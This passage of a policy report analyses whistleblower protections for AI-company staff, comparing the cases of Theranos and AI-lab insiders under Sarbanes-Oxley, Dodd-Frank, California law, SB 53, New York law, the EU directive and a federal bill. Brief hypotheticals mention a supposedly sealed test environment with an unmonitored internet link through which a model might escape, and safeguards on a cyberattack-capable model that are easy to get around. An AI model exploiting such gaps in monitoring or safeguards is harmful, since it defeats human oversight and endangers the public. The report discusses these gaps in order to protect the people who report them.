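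| xAI: Kim | Dismissed him | His written report, Hendrycks's account, tests of Grok | A California court; independent testers, for bias in public versions of Grok |
| Figure AI: Gruendel | Weakened his safety plan and dismissed him | Force measurements, versions of the plan, his reviews | A federal court |
| OpenAI: Beiermeister | Dismissed her for a reason she denies | HR records and the dates of both complaints | A court, if she sues |
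| OpenAI: testing warnings | Set the warnings aside | Internal messages and test logs | Outside auditors, if they get full access |
| Anthropic: Coxon | Nothing that he alleged | His account, and colleagues who agreed | Nobody yet, for a forecast about the end of the decade |

Contracts and equity have been important at AI companies, as the exit papers Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign show. They may give employers even more power there than at Theranos, because a good AI researcher can replace a job much more easily than a stake worth more than a million dollars.

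There is much less evidence that AI companies have copied Theranos's other tactics. Kim doesn't allege that xAI threatened to sue him or had him followed. xAI did sue OpenAI in a trade-secrets case involving eight former xAI employees whom OpenAI had hired. A judge dismissed the case twice, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. An engineer at xAI might reasonably have found the lawsuit intimidating, but it concerned people who moved to a competitor, not people who reported a danger.

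Accusing an AI company of Theranos's tactics requires evidence like the lawyers' letter and the payments to investigators that came out through Holmes's trial. A company's past use of a harsh exit agreement does not show that it spies on its critics.

AI companies also have no close equivalent of CMS to investigate staff complaints. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that provides for external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. These arrangements could give worried employees someone useful to talk to, but they began as voluntary promises, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

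### Warnings about things that have not happened

Erika Cheung could show that the machine had measured a vitamin D sample incorrectly because the sample's value was known. If a good machine fails 5% of its quality checks and a bad one fails 25%, the good one will pass twenty checks in a row about 36% of the time, and the bad one about 0.3% of the time. A laboratory can therefore tell them apart in a few days.

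A forecast like Hubinger's is very different. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 10%, and another puts it at zero. If ten years pass safely, both will say they expected this. Someone who initially thought the two researchers were equally likely to be right should still give the first a 47% chance of being right. If the catastrophe happens, that settles the question, but too late to be useful.

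This makes it easy for a company to treat a safety warning as a difference of opinion, and sometimes it is one. Serious researchers disagree widely about these probabilities. An executive who rejects Coxon's forecast is acting differently from Ramesh Balwani, who belittled Shultz for objecting to discarded readings.

Many warnings about the future depend on facts that people can check now. Suppose an engineer reports that a supposedly sealed test environment is connected to the internet and that nobody reads its logs at weekends. She can't prove that a model will escape, but a colleague could confirm both facts in an afternoon. Executives would then have to decide whether to run the test anyway.

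## Which laws protect insiders at private companies

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has instead protected workers one field at a time, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* points out, and the states have added laws of their own. An engineer who is fired for reporting that a supposedly sealed test environment has an internet connection may have no claim, because the danger she reported may not be a crime.

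Four tests show how far any of these laws would help her:

- **Person:** Does the law cover someone in her position, for example a contractor or a former employee?
- **Subject:** Does it cover what she reported, or only certain crimes?
- **Recipient:** Does it protect a report to the person she told?
- **Remedy:** What can she get if she wins?

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. It protects staff of listed companies who report securities fraud, a few related frauds or breaches of SEC rules. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. A worker who wins a retaliation claim gets her job back, with back pay and legal costs. Employers can't force these claims into arbitration.

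*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries' employees in 2010. In Lawson v. FMR (2014), the Supreme Court decided that the law also covers employees of a listed company's private contractors. The workers in that case were employees of private firms that managed mutual funds, and the funds had no staff of their own.

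A Theranos chemist might have tried to use Lawson by arguing that Theranos was a contractor for Walgreens, a publicly traded company. That argument would probably have failed, because the workers in Lawson reported fraud affecting shareholders of the funds they served, while the Theranos staff reported faulty blood tests.

An AI company's staff gain this protection when it lists its shares, as Anthropic did in November 2026. But the protection covers only reports of fraud on investors or breaches of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. An engineer would be protected if she reported that her company had misled shareholders about its safety tests, but not if she reported only that the tests were too weak.

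### The Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more useful at a startup because it also covers private companies. A worker can go straight to federal court and seek double back pay, but only if she reported to the SEC.

In Digital Realty v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation does not cover employees who haven't reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, an executive at a property company, said it had fired him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers, but he hadn't told the SEC. His employer was listed, so he could have used Sarbanes-Oxley instead. At a private startup, neither law usually protects an employee who reports suspected fraud only to her managers. Her safest course is to write to the SEC before she tells her boss, so the law oddly encourages her to go to the SEC first even when her boss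 might have fixed the problem. Appeals courts have also let employers send Dodd-Frank claims to arbitration.

Other federal laws can apply to a startup that does business with the government. The False Claims Act forbids retaliation against people who try to stop fraud on the government, so it might have helped a Theranos worker who objected to billing Medicare for unreliable tests. Gitau and colleagues also describe a 2013 law that protects employees of federal contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Some staff at AI companies with federal contracts may therefore already have more protection than they realise.

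### California Labor Code section 1102.5

Theranos, Uber and OpenAI all had their headquarters in California, so their staff could seek protection under the state's general whistleblower law, which applies to private companies of any size. An employee can report to a government agency, her own manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that someone is breaking a law or regulation, but she doesn't have to be right. The law also protects her if she refuses to take part in something illegal. If she wins a retaliation claim, she can get damages and legal fees, and the company may have to pay a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

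Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, call this the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at leading AI companies, but stress that it covers only violations of law. They imagine a company whose new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, publicly misdescribes its test results and releases the model. A prosecutor might find some law that this breaks, but an employee who reported it would be risking her job on that possibility.

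Section 1102.5 also has an exception for trade secrets. The law doesn't stop an employer from acting against someone who has breached the confidentiality of those secrets, so Theranos's lawyers could have disputed Cheung's protection even if she had written only to regulators.

### Who has to prove the motive

In a discrimination case, the worker must show that her employer would not have acted without the retaliatory motive. Under Sarbanes-Oxley and the California law, she has to show only that her report was a contributing factor in the decision. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

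Suppose a company fires an engineer who complained about safety and also missed her deadlines. The jurors find that the complaint played some part, but they think it 60% likely that the company would have fired her for the deadlines alone. She would lose under the discrimination rule but win under Sarbanes-Oxley, because 60% is well below the clear and convincing proof the employer would need. In Murray v. UBS Securities (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that a worker bringing a Sarbanes-Oxley claim doesn't have to prove that her employer meant to retaliate.

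California has since gone further. Its law presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer shows otherwise, according to Gitau and colleagues. xAI fired Devin Kim on 15 September 2025, so the 90-day window goes back to 17 June. Kim says he sent his written report on discrimination and spoke to Musk within that window, but he still has to show that the law protected what he reported.

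An employee who expects to lose her job could abuse this rule by filing a complaint first. But a company with a good reason to dismiss her will usually have emails or reviews from before the complaint, and those should be enough to rebut the presumption.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. Its whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover contractors, or an engineer on a product team who notices something alarming.

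The threshold for danger is high. The employee must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical cyberattacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below the financial threshold. A chatbot that harmed thousands of vulnerable people one at a time might not qualify either, because the harm would not come from a single incident.

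She can also report a violation of SB 53's own safety rules. In either case, the law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague covered by the law who can investigate, but not reports to a newspaper. If she sues and wins, the company must pay her legal fees, and a court can order it to stop retaliating.

The biggest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update each employee on her report every month and tell their directors about reports every quarter, except any director the report accuses. At Theranos, a similar rule would have put Tyler Shultz's complaint in front of the whole board. His grandfather's reaction suggests this might not have been enough, but the other directors would have found it harder to say they didn't know about the complaint.

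Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. That is a fair criticism of the law's whistleblower clauses, but SB 53 also helps employees those clauses don't cover. It requires the biggest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so ignoring the framework now violates state law. Section 1102.5 therefore protects any employee who reports this, including an engineer on a product team.

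### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act sets safety duties for frontier AI developers, but the state's general whistleblower law, Labor Law section 740, probably matters more to their employees. Since 2022, section 740 has protected people who report either a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Sayidali and colleagues find that most states protect only reports of illegality, and they single out New York as the exception. The law also covers former employees and contractors, but workers generally must try to tell a supervisor before going to an authority. It is also of limited use to staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco.

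In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can protect contractors, job applicants and colleagues who help a whistleblower. If a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. The directive can also protect people who go to the press, if they meet its conditions. The European Commission's AI Office also runs a reporting channel, which Gitau and colleagues describe as the first in the world to specialise in AI.

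The directive still doesn't cover a danger that breaks no rule. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignores such a risk may be breaking the law. The main limit is geographic, because workers rely on the national laws that put the directive into effect, and those laws are unlikely to help an engineer fired in California by an American company.

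### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, three of them Democrats, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Their main reason, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), is that restrictive severance agreements and NDAs at AI companies discourage staff from going to the government.

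Under the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), current and former employees and contractors could report three kinds of problem:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal cutting-edge AI technology
- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

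Whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed. They could tell a regulator, the police, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with it.

Sayidali and colleagues note that the "substantial and specific" standard has applied to federal employees for decades, and that courts haven't interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe. Bullock and Arnold expect the standard to exclude highly speculative fears about the future. The engineer who found an internet connection in a sealed test environment would probably qualify, since she can name the fault and the harm it might cause, but a researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% probably would not.

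A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department hadn't reached a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal jury. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal fees. The burden of proof would be the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

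The bill offers no reward, though, even to a researcher who gives up valuable equity to report a dangerous model. By contrast, Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025, which is about $5 million each on average.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the bill's time limit for filing a claim as six years. But workers must complain to the Labor Department before they can go to court, and the bill takes its procedure for those complaints from a law for airline workers, which allows only 90 days. Unless Congress adds a longer deadline, someone who spends four months looking for a lawyer might lose her claim.

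### Critics who want a stronger bill

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but suggest many amendments. Their best point is about the words "failure to appropriately respond". A federal employee has to show only that she reasonably believed there was a danger, while an AI employee would also have to address how her company responded to it. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so an employer could cite almost any meeting or memo as one. xAI, for example, could say that it had hired a safety adviser.

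Insiders also worry about equity. The median pay of an Anthropic engineer is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and 44% to 57% of that is equity. Courts haven't settled whether back pay includes unvested shares. If it covers only salary, an award of double back pay would equal 86% to 112% of the pay the engineer lost, so it might not fully compensate her.

Many of the people best placed to notice a problem don't work for the developer. The bill doesn't cover researchers at independent organisations that test models under a partnership, because the developer neither employs nor pays them. This gap will matter more as outside testing grows. In September 2026, California created systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to Lau and colleagues. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a private AI system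 under a written agreement.

A worker whose visa depends on her employer could have to leave the US if she loses her job, and double back pay years later would not undo that. The proposed amendment would let her stay and work for up to two years at a time while her complaint is pending.

Gitau and colleagues also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. A company with revenue of $5 billion could be fined up to $50 million per violation, whereas Foot Locker paid the SEC $148,000 over its exit agreements. A board would notice a fine of that size. Their proposal to imprison managers for up to five years in serious cases is harder to defend. Retaliation often has mixed motives, and a manager who feared prison might keep an incompetent engineer on a safety team because she had once complained.

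### Risks to secrets and security

A law that protects too much could also do harm. Bullock and Arnold point out that a disgruntled employee might take valuable technology to a competitor and call it whistleblowing. They think the bill handles this risk sensibly because it protects only reports made inside the company or to the government. It also covers only "lawful" acts, so it would probably not protect an engineer who copied a model onto her own laptop.

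The bill is less reassuring on security because it protects a report to any member of Congress and, unlike the federal immunity for trade secrets, does not require the employee to make it in confidence. Few congressional offices are equipped to protect technical details that a foreign intelligence service would want. Congress could fix this by naming a few offices with secure systems to receive such details, while still letting employees describe the danger in general terms to any member.

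Reports to the public are riskier still. Gitau and colleagues would protect them when official channels have failed, when those channels would be futile or lead to retaliation, or when the danger is serious and imminent, unless the information is classified. That exception is too narrow. Instructions for getting a chatbot to help with a biological weapon may not be classified, and publishing them could cause the disaster the employee wanted to prevent. A better rule would protect employees for telling the public that the safeguards fail, but not for explaining how to defeat them.

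Employers could also object that the bill is too broad. It applies to almost any business and covers any violation of federal law committed "during" the development or use of AI, so a dispute about overtime on an AI project might qualify. Such breadth could lead to more lawsuits, but a company can avoid most of the cost by not punishing people who report lawbreaking. Bullock and Arnold found little opposition in 2025, and even some commentators who usually resist AI regulation had reacted well to similar bills.

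### What had happened to the bill by December 2026

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to the Senate committee that handles labour matters, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in Congress on 5 November, Legal 500 reported.

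Two other AI bills failed in the same way that month. Senator Rand Paul stopped one that would have required a "kill switch" in advanced models (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A Republican objection blocked the other, an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*, 2026). Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements. That argument is much less persuasive against a whistleblower law, which would help Congress understand the technology.

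The bill's protections could also become law through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June, Grassley and Coons submitted nearly the same protections as an amendment to it. Submitting an amendment is easy, though. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists 90 others with numbers just below theirs, and the Senate had set all of them aside for possible later action. In mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. By 1 December, lawmakers were still negotiating the final text, and much of the argument was about selling chips to China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

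Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors may have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses and may want a broader AI law, which could include the whistleblower protections or take priority over them.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that included whistleblower protections. They later split it up, moving its rules for the most powerful models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*, reported that the draft would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models, and that Trahan's office expected federal rules to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

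This could weaken whistleblower protection even if section 1102.5 survived, which it probably would because it is a general employment law. If SB 53's safety duties disappeared, section 1102.5 would no longer protect an employee who reported that her company had broken them. New federal duties might fill the gap, depending on what they required. By late November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal law, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

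### How the laws would have applied to five whistleblowers

The table treats each law as if it had been in force at the time and had applied where the person worked. Several answers are judgment calls, and a court might disagree with them.

| Law | Tyler Shultz | Erika Cheung | Susan Fowler | Daniel Kokotajlo | Devin Kim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No, private company | No, private company | No, private company | No, private company | No, private company |
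| Dodd-Frank | Only after he told the SEC | No, she wrote to CMS | No, not about securities | No, refusing to sign isn't a report | No, he reported internally |
| California section 1102.5 | Yes, for his email to Holmes | Yes, for reports to managers and CMS | Yes, for complaints to HR | Probably not, he alleged no violation | Only for suspected illegality |
| New York section 740 | Yes, for the same email | Yes, for the same reports | Yes, for the same complaints | Doubtful, his warning was general | Probably |
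| SB 53 | No, not about AI | No, not about AI | No, not about AI | Only for reporting a catastrophic risk, if his job qualified | Probably, for his warnings about weapons |
| EU directive, including AI Act breaches | Probably, perhaps even for talking to the Journal | Probably, perhaps even for talking to the Journal | No, other EU laws cover harassment | Only for reporting a breach | Only for reporting a breach |
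| Federal AI bill | No, not about AI | No, not about AI | No, not about AI | Only for reports to officials or managers | Probably |

Section 1102.5 already protected internal reports when Shultz and Cheung worked at Theranos, but their main problem was that Theranos sent lawyers and investigators after them for talking to a journalist, which none of the American laws in the table protects. It is also less clear that section 1102.5 covers threats against former employees.

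Discrimination law also covered Fowler's complaints, so she had better protection than the table suggests, but her employer did not take the law seriously.

These laws fit Kokotajlo's case worst, because OpenAI put his equity at risk for refusing to promise to keep quiet, not for reporting anything. SB 53 and the federal bill would stop a company from enforcing such a promise against someone who makes certain reports to the government. But he wanted to criticise OpenAI in public, and for that he would have had to rely on contract law, or on the bad publicity that made the company back down.

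Kim gains most from the AI laws. His warning that Grok could help people make biological weapons is close to what SB 53 describes, and under the federal bill he would not have to show that xAI was breaking the law. His study of political and racial bias fits both less well, unless the bias amounted to illegal discrimination.

### What the companies' own policies add

Company policies can protect reports that no statute covers. Anthropic's staff can report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy even if nothing illegal has happened, and the company's promise about non-disparagement clauses could protect public criticism like Kokotajlo's. OpenAI's anonymous hotline adds less to legal protections than it once did, because SB 53 now requires the biggest developers to offer their safety staff a similar channel.

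A published policy can be useful even before anyone reports anything. A new employee can find out where to take a concern without asking her manager, and outsiders can compare the policy with what the company does. The whistleblower group AIWI campaigns for more developers to publish their policies.

A company's policy protects employees only to the extent that the company is willing to follow it, as Fowler found with Uber's HR department. The company can usually rewrite the policy, and it is the first to decide whether a manager has broken it. An employee who wanted to enforce the policy in court might have to show that it was a binding contract, and US employers commonly state in their staff handbooks that nothing in them is a contract.

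A company could strengthen its promise not to retaliate by writing it into each employment contract and equity agreement, extending it to former staff and outside testers, and letting an independent arbitrator of the employee's choosing decide disputes at the company's expense. It could also agree in advance to let the employee keep vesting her equity until the dispute ends, so that she could afford to wait for a decision.
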